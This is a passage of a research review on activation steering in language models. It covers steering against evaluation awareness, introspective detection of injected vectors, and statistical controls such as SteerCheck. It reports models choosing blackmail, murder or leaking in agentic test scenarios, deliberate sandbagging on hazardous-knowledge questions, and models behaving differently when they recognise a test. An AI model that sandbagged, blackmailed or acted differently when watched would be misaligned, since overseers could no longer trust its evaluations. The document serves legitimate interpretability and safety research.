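Steering at every layer makes the difference larger. Fresh noise vectors for each of 64 layers, at a strength of 0.1, are nearly perpendicular and add up to $0.1 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.8$ times the length of a hidden state. Contrastive vectors from neighbouring layers tend to be similar, because the residual stream carries information forward. If all 64 pointed the same way, they would add up to 6.4 times that length. Real contrastive vectors fall in between, but even a partial match between layers gives them a much larger total effect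 than fresh noise.

A vector from a single pair of sentences also contains everything that differs between the two hidden states, including quirks that would mostly cancel in an average over many pairs. The "Testing vs. Conversation" vector comes from a single pair too, so the shelf vector is a fair match in this respect.

### Entanglement, overlap or a tipping point

GLM-5 may represent shelf positions and conduct along related directions. English uses "high" and "low" for both moral standing and physical position, so its training text could have linked the two. If so, steering with other pairs about height, such as "upstairs" and "downstairs", should affect blackmail in the same way, while steering with pairs about left and right should not.

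The overlap could also be accidental. Differences between real states are less spread out than isotropic noise, so two unrelated ones can easily have a cosine of 0.2 or −0.2, and steering strongly along one also steers noticeably along the other. This could be tested by removing the evaluation direction from the shelf vector before steering. If the overlap explains the effect, most of the effect should disappear.

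The cosine alone can understate how similar two vectors are, because errors in estimating them lower it. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore compares the cosine with a ceiling that reflects how reliably each vector can be estimated. In two Qwen models, the vectors for the benign and malign versions of hiding an instruction were as similar as that ceiling allowed, so they were effectively the same direction.

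A third explanation is that the effect may depend more on the scenario than on the vector. If the model is close to undecided, almost any vector that affects the decision at all will have a visible effect. Suppose the log-odds of blackmail change in proportion to the strength of the push. A push that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a blackmail rate of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises a rate of 1 per cent only to 2.7 per cent.

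*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) contains data that fit this account. The experiment used six random steering directions and measured two kinds of deception, leaving information out and making it up.

| | Unsteered | Range over six random directions | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 49.7% | 40.2–63.8% | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| Fabrication | 6.2% | 3.1–11.8% | 0.5 to 2.0 times |

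The random directions changed the odds of fabrication at least as much as the odds of omission, but the omission rate varied by 24 percentage points and the fabrication rate by only 9.

A tipping point would also help explain why blackmail stayed near zero in Claude Opus 4.6 whichever vector was used. Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its original blackmail tests, so later Claude models may be too far from the tipping point for a small perturbation to matter. If so, a null result from the evaluation vectors doesn't show that recognising the test has no influence on Claude's behaviour.

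The two shelf directions have opposite effects, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation, since damage should change behaviour the same way whichever sign the vector has. But opposite effects don't show that the direction is meaningful, because when a model responds smoothly, reversing any small push reverses its effect.

### Automated grading and a Gaussian control

A September 2026 study tested the tipping-point explanation. Researchers built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that a script would check the answer and the other stated that a person would rate it. They added the vector at layer 36 at every token. Steering towards the script made the model more likely to choose lethal or disloyal actions in two scenarios from the same family as the blackmail test, while steering towards the person made it less likely to. Steering hardly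 changed the model's behaviour in the blackmail scenario itself, apart from a slight improvement when steering towards the script.

In one prompt a script checked for correctness, and in the other a person judged overall quality, so the prompts differed in both the grader and the criterion. In a follow-up, another researcher separated these two differences and added a Gaussian random vector of the same length as the original. Each cell below gives two results at a strength of 0.3, first for steering towards the human or quality side, then for steering towards the script or correctness side. For the Gaussian vector, the two signs have no meaning.

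| Vector | Murder | Leaking | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contrast | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 | 88.1% / 79.6% |
| Script or human only | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 | 87.6% / 83.2% |
| Correctness or quality only | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 | 86.3% / 82.5% |
| Gaussian | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 | 85.3% / 85.7% |

Switching the Gaussian vector's sign made almost no difference on reward hacking or TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, so the original vector's effects there look specific. In the leaking scenario, the Gaussian vector moved the rate from 94 to 48 per cent, nearly as large a change as the original vector produced. This is surprising because isotropic noise is supposed to be an easy control to beat. At a strength of 0.1, the rates were closer, at 78 and 62 per cent.

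The difference may come from how the tests are built. An agentic scenario such as this one puts the model in much the same situation on every run, so a random vector shifts the same decision in the same direction each time. Across a benchmark with hundreds of different questions, those shifts can cancel out. They can partly cancel across Anthropic's set of 100 tempting scenarios, but very little in a single blackmail scenario. The follow-up used only one Gaussian vector, so it can't show how often a random vector has an effect this large.

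### Models whose behaviour outside the test is known

In all of these experiments, nobody knew how the model would have behaved in real use, so nobody could check whether steering had revealed that behavior. Hua and colleagues (ICLR 2026) avoided this problem by training a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. They built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector couldn't have encoded the trained habit.

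Hua reports that steering produced the deployment behaviour on prompts that would otherwise trigger the evaluation behaviour, and also worked in the other direction. This is the clearest evidence that a vector for evaluation awareness can make a model behave during a test as it would in deployment. It is less clear how far the result extends to behaviour that nobody deliberately trained. A coding habit tied to a learned cue may be easier to switch off than caution about harmful requests, which can depend on much more than whether the model recognises a test.

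*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar approach, with a model that outputs a marker more often when the prompt looks like an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero. Stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering vectors worked less well than the prompts.

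Researchers also know the right answer in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, if they first measure what the model can do. In one such test, Llama 3.3 70B got 58.6 per cent of 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity right when asked to do its best, and 15.6 per cent when told to underperform. The researchers then steered the underperforming model along 15 SAE features at four strengths each and calculated how much of the lost accuracy came back:

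$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}.$$

Some features related to evaluation or sandbagging recovered about as much as features for expertise and truthfulness, and more than unrelated ones. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They chose all 15 features by hand, so the test doesn't show how well random features would have done.

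The recovery score also has a misleading zero point. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The model scored only 15.6 per cent, so it must have been avoiding answers it knew to be right. A disturbance that reduced it to guessing would count as a recovery of 22 per cent without revealing any knowledge. The score also excluded invalid answers, so a vector that made the model produce a lot of gibberish could still do well on the remaining answers.

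Adding a short note to the end of the prompt was also effective. The note told the model that it was deployed, not being evaluated, and that it needn't worry about being shut down. The researchers don't expect this to work on a model that is good at sandbagging, since the note might make it more suspicious that it is being tested.

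## Whether models notice or resist an injected vector

A model might react to being steered, for instance by reporting that something is wrong or by returning to the question after drifting off it. This matters for evaluators who use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, because they assume that the vector changes only how the model represents its situation. Several experiments since 2025 have measured such reactions. In this section, a model "notices" a vector if its report depends on the disturbance inside the model, whether or not the model experiences anything.

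### Asking a model about an injected concept

Jack Lindsey introduced the usual protocol, concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. He began adding the vector to Claude's activations just before the question about injected thoughts and continued until the end of Claude's answer.

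A reply counted as a success only if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because steering makes a model write about the concept, and a model that has already written "bread", for example, could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The production Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, but not with one near 20 per cent.

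Random vectors had no effect until their norm matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main test. Even then, they had an effect in 9 of 100 trials. The difference between nine and none is unlikely to be chance, so Claude seems to react to noise occasionally. Isotropic noise is a weak control, so the weaker reaction to it doesn't show that Claude's reports depend on what a vector means.

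Lindsey also reversed the concept vectors, and at strength 4 the reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals. A reversed "bread" vector is as realistic a direction as the original, but it has no obvious meaning, and the words Claude named showed no pattern. This suggests a realistic direction may be enough to trigger a report. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly found that Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B could detect an injection without reliably naming the concept.

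### A push towards "yes"

To check whether an injection simply makes "yes" more likely, whatever the question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, failed the same check. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into the model and compared its logits for "yes" and "no". A strong injection at the first layer shifted the difference towards "yes" by 3.19 when they asked about an injection, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The apparent detection accuracy was 97.3 per cent because any rise above the uninjected baseline counted as a detection. That baseline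 favoured "no" by 3.96, so the logits still favoured "no" on average after the injection.

This explanation works less well for larger models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected both A minus B and B minus A into Gemma3-27B. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of the two. It detected both in 23.3 per cent of pairs of concepts that it detected fairly often, and in 3.2 per cent of pairs that it rarely detected.

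Macar and colleagues traced detection to MLP features that promote the answer "no" by default. Injections along many different directions suppress these features. Gemma acquired the ability to detect injections in post-training. Before that, it reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. Post-training also seems to hide the ability, because removing a direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

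### Gaussian noise as a control for self-report

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed a fixed opening exchange. They removed the vector before asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the only evidence of it was in the keys and values that attention had stored for the earlier tokens. They measured the probability of "yes" directly, which detects changes too small to notice in sampled replies.

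The result depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt contained only an accurate description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also explained how transformers carry information forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. When the question was vaguer, asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68 per cent without any document and 84 per cent with a passage of meaningless Latin filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection raised the false alarm rate to 97 per cent.

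Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced the concept vectors in 16 of their 24 prompting conditions with Gaussian noise of the same length at each layer. They tested nine concepts with ten random seeds each.

| Change in the probability of "yes" | Concept vectors | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 conditions | +21.1 points | +0.24 points |
| Condition with the largest noise effect | +45.1 points | +10.9 points |

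The exception combined the vague question with a poetic text about salience. That condition alone raises the noise average, since the other 15 must average about −0.5 points.

The noise control, although matching the length has faults of its own, is evidence that not every disturbance of this length makes Qwen answer "yes". Almost any coherent direction might still do so. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the signal is specific to interpretable concept directions, but Lindsey's reversed vectors worked without a clear interpretation. A stricter control would be a vector computed from the difference between two unrelated sentences, like the shelf vector that changed GLM-5's blackmail rate. The noise result is also uninformative in some conditions, because real concepts add only 0.1 points there, which leaves little difference between concepts and noise to detect.

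Injecting noise also can't rule out a bias towards "yes" that concept vectors cause but noise doesn't. To test for one, the researchers asked unrelated questions after injecting real concepts. Responses to questions with clear factual answers shifted by less than 0.2 points, but this is weak evidence against such a bias. Going from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If "yes" started at 0.001 per cent, the same factor would raise it to only 0.08 per cent.

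Ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, make a better test. The probability of "yes" starts near 50 per cent for these questions, and multiplying the odds by 82 would raise it to about 99. It changed by at most 8 points, so the injection didn't push every answer towards "yes" equally. But for questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability changed by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it changed more than it did for the question about injection. The injection may therefore act partly on answers the model is uncertain about.

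Qwen's hidden states also carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers asked the model to pick a number from a shuffled list of nine concepts and read its preferences at a late layer. These preferences contained up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. Neither noise nor a bias towards "yes" could explain this. But the concept could have persisted in the stored states and influenced the choice without the model representing it as injected. In fact, identification was best under prompts where detection was at chance.

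Even when a model correctly reports an injection, it may not be detecting a change to its activations specifically. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that manipulated the input text without intervening on the activations. Models could not reliably distinguish these trials from real injections, which suggests that they detect something unusual without identifying its source.

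Other models report noise if it is strong enough. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether anyone had perturbed their processing of a sentence. Without noise, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the highest noise level, most did so at least 95.9 per cent of the time. The near-zero result in Qwen therefore holds for the strengths, layers and prompts tested, but doesn't show that noise is generally undetectable.

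### Naming the altered position

Asking a model to choose among several options avoids its bias towards answering "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B to identify the sentence. The model had shown only a bias towards "yes" in the earlier test, but here it chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It succeeded only when the concept was injected in early layers.

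Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added the option of answering "none". Their prompt lists ten words with labels from 0 to 9. In an injected trial, they change the hidden state at one word's position $p$ to

$$h'_p = h_p + \alpha\,\|h_p\|\,v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is a unit-length concept vector. In a clean trial, they change nothing. They score only the first token of the answer, so the model has none of its own answer to read.

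This design distinguishes correct reports from a general tendency to report something. A model that always claimed a change would fail every clean trial. Because the researchers inject at each position in turn, a model that always named the same position would be right in a tenth of the injected trials. The table shows their results with the digits in order, including a control with random vectors of the same length.

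| Model | Correct position, concept vector | Correct position, random vector | Any position, random vector | Any position, clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

The models reported a change no more often when injected with random vectors than on clean trials. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector and conclude that the mechanism responds to what they injected. But the comparison favours the concept vectors, because the researchers searched a large vocabulary for the 300 concepts that each model located best and chose the layer and strength to suit concept vectors. They did not filter the random vectors.

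Qwen and Llama also showed some ability to locate the random vectors. When they named a position under noise, Qwen was right 25 per cent of the time (0.84 out of 3.37) and Llama 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Gemma was never right.

Zou and colleagues found that one group of attention heads, which they call gate heads, controls whether the model reports a change, while a separate group, the router heads, controls which position it names. To test this, they ran the model with an injection at one position and again with an injection at another, then combined the gate heads' outputs from the first run with the router heads' outputs from the second. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5 per cent. Restoring the gate heads' clean outputs suppressed reports even when the router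 heads still carried a position. Noise may therefore reach the router heads without affecting the gate heads enough to trigger a report, though this would need a direct test.

The position task doesn't remove every bias. When the researchers shuffled the digits, Llama named a position in 87 per cent of clean trials. The task may also be easier than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the final token's hidden state in OLMo 3 32B to identify which of nine sentences had been altered. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. The classifier reached 37.2 per cent even when the model's weights were random. By the end of pretraining, the model's own answers were right 89.6 per cent of the time. A strong injection is evidently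 easy to detect from the hidden state, and a model can learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

### Correcting an answer while the steering continues

A model can also react to steering without being asked about it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes steering Llama-3.3-70B with SAE features unrelated to the question. When the researchers asked the model how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions, it began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering continued.

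The researchers set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 replies, and in 3.8 per cent it restarted and improved. The four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 replies. Contrastive vectors made from Wikipedia titles produced successful corrections at a similar rate, 3.6 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on SAE directions.

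To find features involved in the corrections, the researchers compared Llama's activations on questions paired with their own answers and on questions paired with answers to something else. They identified 26 features and set them to zero during steering. As a control, they zeroed three random sets of 26 features, matched by activity.

| Features set to zero | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
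|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random matched features, three sets | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The fall from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent is about 2.8 standard errors if the replies are independent. The small rise with the random sets is within the margin of error. Most corrections still occurred when the 26 features were zeroed, so the features contribute to the behaviour but don't fully account for it. A repeat on 20 new questions adds little evidence, because zeroing all 26 features reduced successful corrections only from about 12 to 9.

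Random directions would have been a much weaker control. They have no feature activation to set to zero, and projecting 26 of them out of Llama's 8,192-dimensional state would remove only about 0.3 per cent of its squared length on average. Unmatched dictionary features would be little better, since most are inactive on most tokens. Removing the matched sets disturbs the model about as often and as much as removing the selected features, so the comparison tests whether the choice of active features matters.

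But the random features may not match the selected ones in the off-topic passages before a correction, where the match matters most. The researchers measured activity on unsteered text, but the selected features were 4.4 times as active in those passages as in ordinary replies. Unless the random features also became more active there, zeroing them was a smaller edit than zeroing the selected features.

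Off-topic text alone can cause a restart, so a restart also doesn't show that the model noticed the vector. The researchers had Llama continue the beginnings of off-topic replies without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the same questions under steering. About 95 per cent of the corrections made without steering improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The vector therefore seems to have made corrections rarer and worse.

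How the model stays on topic after a correction is harder to explain. Under continued steering, text after a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text after an on-topic passage of the same length. The researchers suggest that the wording of the correction may help, or that the model may actively resist the vector. But they selected episodes in which the correction had improved the answer, which favours the natural corrections in this comparison.

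### How a reaction changes the experiment

A steering experiment is supposed to show how a model's usual computation responds to one altered quantity. If the model reacts to the alteration itself, the output also reflects that reaction, which may play no part in an unedited run. Suppose a vector pushes every reply off topic and the model corrects half of them. A judge who grades only the final answers would conclude that the vector works half the time, although it initially worked every time. Successful corrections in Llama were most common at the intermediate strengths that experimenters usually prefer, which change the text without ruining it. Experimenters can reduce the problem by separately grading the text before and after the model restarts its answer.

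If a model detects an injected vector during a test of evaluation awareness, it has good evidence that it is in an experiment, even if the vector is meant to represent ordinary use. This could defeat the purpose of the steering. Asking the model whether it noticed anything is not a sufficient check. In Qwen, the signal for "yes" was strongest a few layers before the output and then weakened, and the model almost always answered "no" under the plainest prompt.

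Noticing a vector doesn't make a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections. The best detected 95.5 per cent of concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms when nothing was injected. Gemma 2 9B, one of the seven, also correctly rejected random vectors of equal length 94 per cent of the time, but its training had included such noise. When the researchers steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave those answers more often than they had before the training. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. Part of the reason is that the untrained models more often produced gibberish under strong steering, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer.

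Scoring only the first token after the edit prevents the model from reacting to its own steered text. The model can still react to the edit within its layers, since the models in the position task could name the altered word in their first token.

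## The SteerCheck audit: what a random control must match

A vector computed from two sentences about a bookshelf changed how often GLM-5 used blackmail, while Gaussian noise hardly changed Qwen's answers about injected thoughts. Whether a steering vector's effect looks specific can therefore depend on the control. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared one steering vector with 960 random vectors of three kinds and measured how closely each random vector resembled it.

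The vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. It is contrastive, computed as the average difference between the hidden states for an answer that contradicts the user and one that agrees. Luo and colleagues added it at layer 28 to every token after the prompt. On 128 test items, it raised the logit of the non-sycophantic answer relative to the sycophantic one by an average of 4.23, which multiplies the odds by about 69.

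### Equal length is not an equal dose

Most experimenters give their random vectors the same length as the vector under test. But later layers respond much more to some directions than to others, so two vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. For small edits,

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average KL divergence between the unedited and edited next-token probabilities, $c$ is the steering strength and $v$ is the direction. The Fisher information matrix $F$ records how strongly those probabilities respond to a small move in any direction. The divergence is the square of the strength times half the model's sensitivity along $v$. If the model is 100 times as sensitive along one direction as along another, vectors of equal length produce divergences that differ by a factor of 100. The vector in the less sensitive direction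 would have to be ten times as long to produce the same divergence.

Luo and colleagues therefore matched the divergence instead of the length. They ran the model on neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy and, without using the sycophancy scores, adjusted each vector's strength until $\kappa$, measured over 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11. If the model chooses between two tokens and an edit lowers the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.72, the divergence is about 0.1. They measured the divergence directly, so the match doesn't depend on the approximation.

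The approximation does help to explain what the match achieves. Let $g$ be the gradient of a behaviour score $s$, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest. The expected change in the score, and the strength needed to reach a given $\kappa$, are

$$\Delta s \approx c\,(g \cdot v), \qquad c \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top F v}}.$$

With $\kappa$ fixed, vectors differ only in how much of their total effect on the output goes into the score, which is what a test of specificity should compare. But the match covers only the neutral prompts, so a vector could still disturb answers to questions about sycophancy more than its controls do. *FishBack* (2026) uses the same approximation but defines side effects as changes in the relative probabilities of the vocabulary tokens that don't express the concept. "Equal off-target KL" can therefore refer to different quantities in different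 papers.

### Three families of random vectors

Luo and colleagues drew 320 vectors of each of three kinds. The first kind, isotropic vectors, could point in any direction. The second were random directions within the subspace spanned by the eight main axes along which hidden states vary. For the third, the researchers reused the answer pairs behind the tested vector but reversed the subtraction for each pair with probability one half, so the average no longer pointed consistently from agreement to disagreement.

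| Random vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Reached the tested vector's 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with tested vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The threshold was 0.01, so the tested vector's average effect beat the isotropic and main-subspace vectors but not those with flipped signs.

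The isotropic family is easy to beat because all its members are nearly perpendicular to the tested vector. Their cosines with it have a standard deviation of 0.014, as expected by chance in 5,120 dimensions. These vectors still raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26 per cent of the tested vector's effect. Since their cosines average almost zero, resemblance to the tested vector can't explain this increase. Perhaps the model normally tends to agree, and any disturbance of this size weakens that tendency.

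The main-subspace family is a harder test than its name suggests, because Luo and colleagues drew its controls from a small space that contains most of the tested vector. For random directions in an eight-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation of their cosine with the tested unit vector is the length of that vector's projection onto the subspace divided by $\sqrt 8$. A standard deviation of 0.338 implies a projection of about 0.96, so roughly nine tenths of the vector's squared length lies in the subspace. None of the 320 controls did as well as the tested vector.

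### Why flipping the signs leaves much of the vector in place

Suppose the difference for each answer pair has a shared component of length 0.6 and an individual component of length 0.8, all perpendicular to one another. Averaging 100 pairs keeps the shared component at 0.6 and shrinks the individual ones to a combined length of 0.08. If the experimenter flips the signs of the differences at random before averaging, the shared component mostly cancels too, falling to a typical size of 0.06, while the individual part stays at 0.08. The shuffled vector is only about a sixth as long as the original, but its cosine with the original is still typically about 0.6, positive or negative. Matching the KL divergence then lengthens the vector and restores much of the shared component's size.

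Using more pairs doesn't help, because both parts of the shuffled vector shrink at the same rate. The overlap depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference:

$$\operatorname{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i^\top u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the unit vector along the average, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. For the sycophancy vector, $A$ is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Luo and colleagues also simulated the flips for three sets of pairs at seven layers each, all in Qwen models. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, so the overlap isn't peculiar to one layer.

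All four flipped-sign vectors that outperformed the tested vector were similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so their results are weak evidence that the tested direction is unspecific. The test result also depended on very few draws. If two such vectors had outperformed the tested one instead of four, the p-value would have been 0.0093 and the tested vector would have passed.

The overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value, which tests the assumption that which answer in a pair is labeled sycophantic makes no difference. Under that assumption, both signs are equally likely for every pair, and the real vector is equivalent to any shuffled vector. The p-value doesn't test whether the vector outperforms vectors unlike itself. Even a pass would not have shown that the vector concerns sycophancy, because the non-sycophantic answer in these pairs always began with "No" and the other with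 "Yes", so a vector for "No" could have passed just as easily.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) raises a similar difficulty. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. This hint made the models choose that answer far more often, though they rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their choice. To test whether the explanation still drew on the hint, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that encoded the option attributed to the expert, edited the hidden state along it, and measured the change in the first token of the explanation. In one model, this edit clearly had a larger effect than one along a covariance-matched random direction. But a direction fitted by the same procedure with scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the original direction's effect, with edits of similar size.

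Eftekharizadeh concludes that the covariance-matched control alone would have missed the problem. This is right if the scrambled direction has little to do with the hint. But the SteerCheck result suggests that a control made by the same procedure can retain much of the original direction. If so, the scrambled direction may have worked because it still partly encoded the hint. The cosine between the scrambled and original directions would help distinguish these explanations.

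### How precise the direction has to be

Luo and colleagues knew each random vector's effect and its cosine similarity to the tested vector, so they could also estimate how similar a vector must be to have the same effect. The table pools all 960 random vectors.

| Average cosine with tested vector | Effect, as a share of the tested vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
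| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction matters, since vectors pointing the other way lowered the score and the exact reverse of the tested vector changed it by −3.90. But vectors at a cosine of 0.30 with the tested one, or 73 degrees away, had nearly three quarters of its effect, so the tested direction is far from the only one that works. This is less surprising given that the tested vector's cosine with the direction in which the score rises fastest is only 0.15, which leaves room for quite different vectors to do almost as well.

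The pattern is a correlation, because the experiment did not set the cosines. Most vectors with large cosines come from the flipped-sign and main-subspace families, which share other properties with the tested vector. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

### The failed tail test and the positive controls

A vector can have a large average effect while making some answers worse. Luo and colleagues therefore also required the tested vector to beat the controls on the seventh-lowest of the 128 item effects, roughly the 5th percentile. The tested vector's value was −1.50, so it made the non-sycophantic answer considerably less likely on at least seven items. It failed this test against all three control families, with corrected p-values of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.79.

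Those values imply that 310 of the 320 isotropic vectors did at least as well on this measure, as did 139 of the main-subspace vectors and 84 of those with flipped signs. Luo and colleagues describe the result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence against it, because they had not measured how sensitive the tail test is. The isotropic comparison seems more informative than that, because the steering vector apparently harmed its worst items more than almost all the isotropic vectors did at the same KL divergence.

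A failure means little if no vector can pass, so the researchers built positive controls, vectors that make Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite continue English text in French. They tested these on 512 items against 999 random vectors per family, and both passed every test, including the one for the tail. A vector for making text less toxic, which the researchers expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passing results failed a conservative check that allowed a slight departure (a factor of 1.10) from the assumption that both signs are equally likely.

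The flipped-sign test may also have been easier for the positive controls. For these, Luo and colleagues reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, but in the sycophancy test they flipped a coin for each pair. If every pair has the same shared component, eight positive and eight negative copies cancel exactly, while coin flips usually leave a remainder. The positive controls' passes therefore don't establish that a good vector can beat the coin-flip version.

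A separate calibration suggests that the coin-flip version is demanding. The researchers made vectors with a known cosine to the direction in which the score rises fastest, and checked which ones exceeded the 95th percentile of all three families. Vectors with a cosine of 0.20 reliably exceeded it, but those with a cosine of 0.15, close to the sycophancy vector's, did not.

Random controls also can't show whether the researchers have named the behaviour correctly. Luo and colleagues tested the vector on 64 facts, each with a user who had it wrong and a user who had it right, using two models and two scoring methods. Steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and method, but lowered it when the user was right in three of them. That looks more like a tendency to contradict the user than like truthfulness, and a vector for contradiction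 could outperform any number of random ones. When human raters judged the models' free answers, steering raised the rate of correct answers to mistaken users by 1.6 percentage points in Qwen, well within the margin of error, and by 17.2 points in DeepSeek.

### How many random vectors are enough

If $b$ of $B$ random vectors do at least as well as the tested one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

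*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact. The added 1 counts the real result as one of the possible outcomes. Without it, the p-value is zero whenever no random draw reaches the real result. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that a p-value of zero makes no sense because a test of every permutation would include the real one.

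The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), for example, reports a p-value below 0.005 because none of 200 random shuffles of the labels reached the real result, and 1/201 is just under that figure. Testing against several families raises the minimum further. Luo and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, the next by two and the largest by one. They began with 100 vectors per family. Even if no random vector had come close, the smallest corrected p-value would have been

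$$3 \times \frac{1}{101} \approx 0.0297,$$

so the experiment could not have met its threshold of 0.01 whatever the model did. With 299 vectors the minimum is exactly 0.01, and with the 320 they finally used it is 0.0093.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) hit the same limit with random resampling in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. One of their analyses made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 resamples each, so no p-value could be below about 0.0001, while the corrected threshold started at 0.000038. Reaching that threshold would have required about 26,000 resamples. They recognised that the analysis could not have found anything significant and reported it as descriptive.

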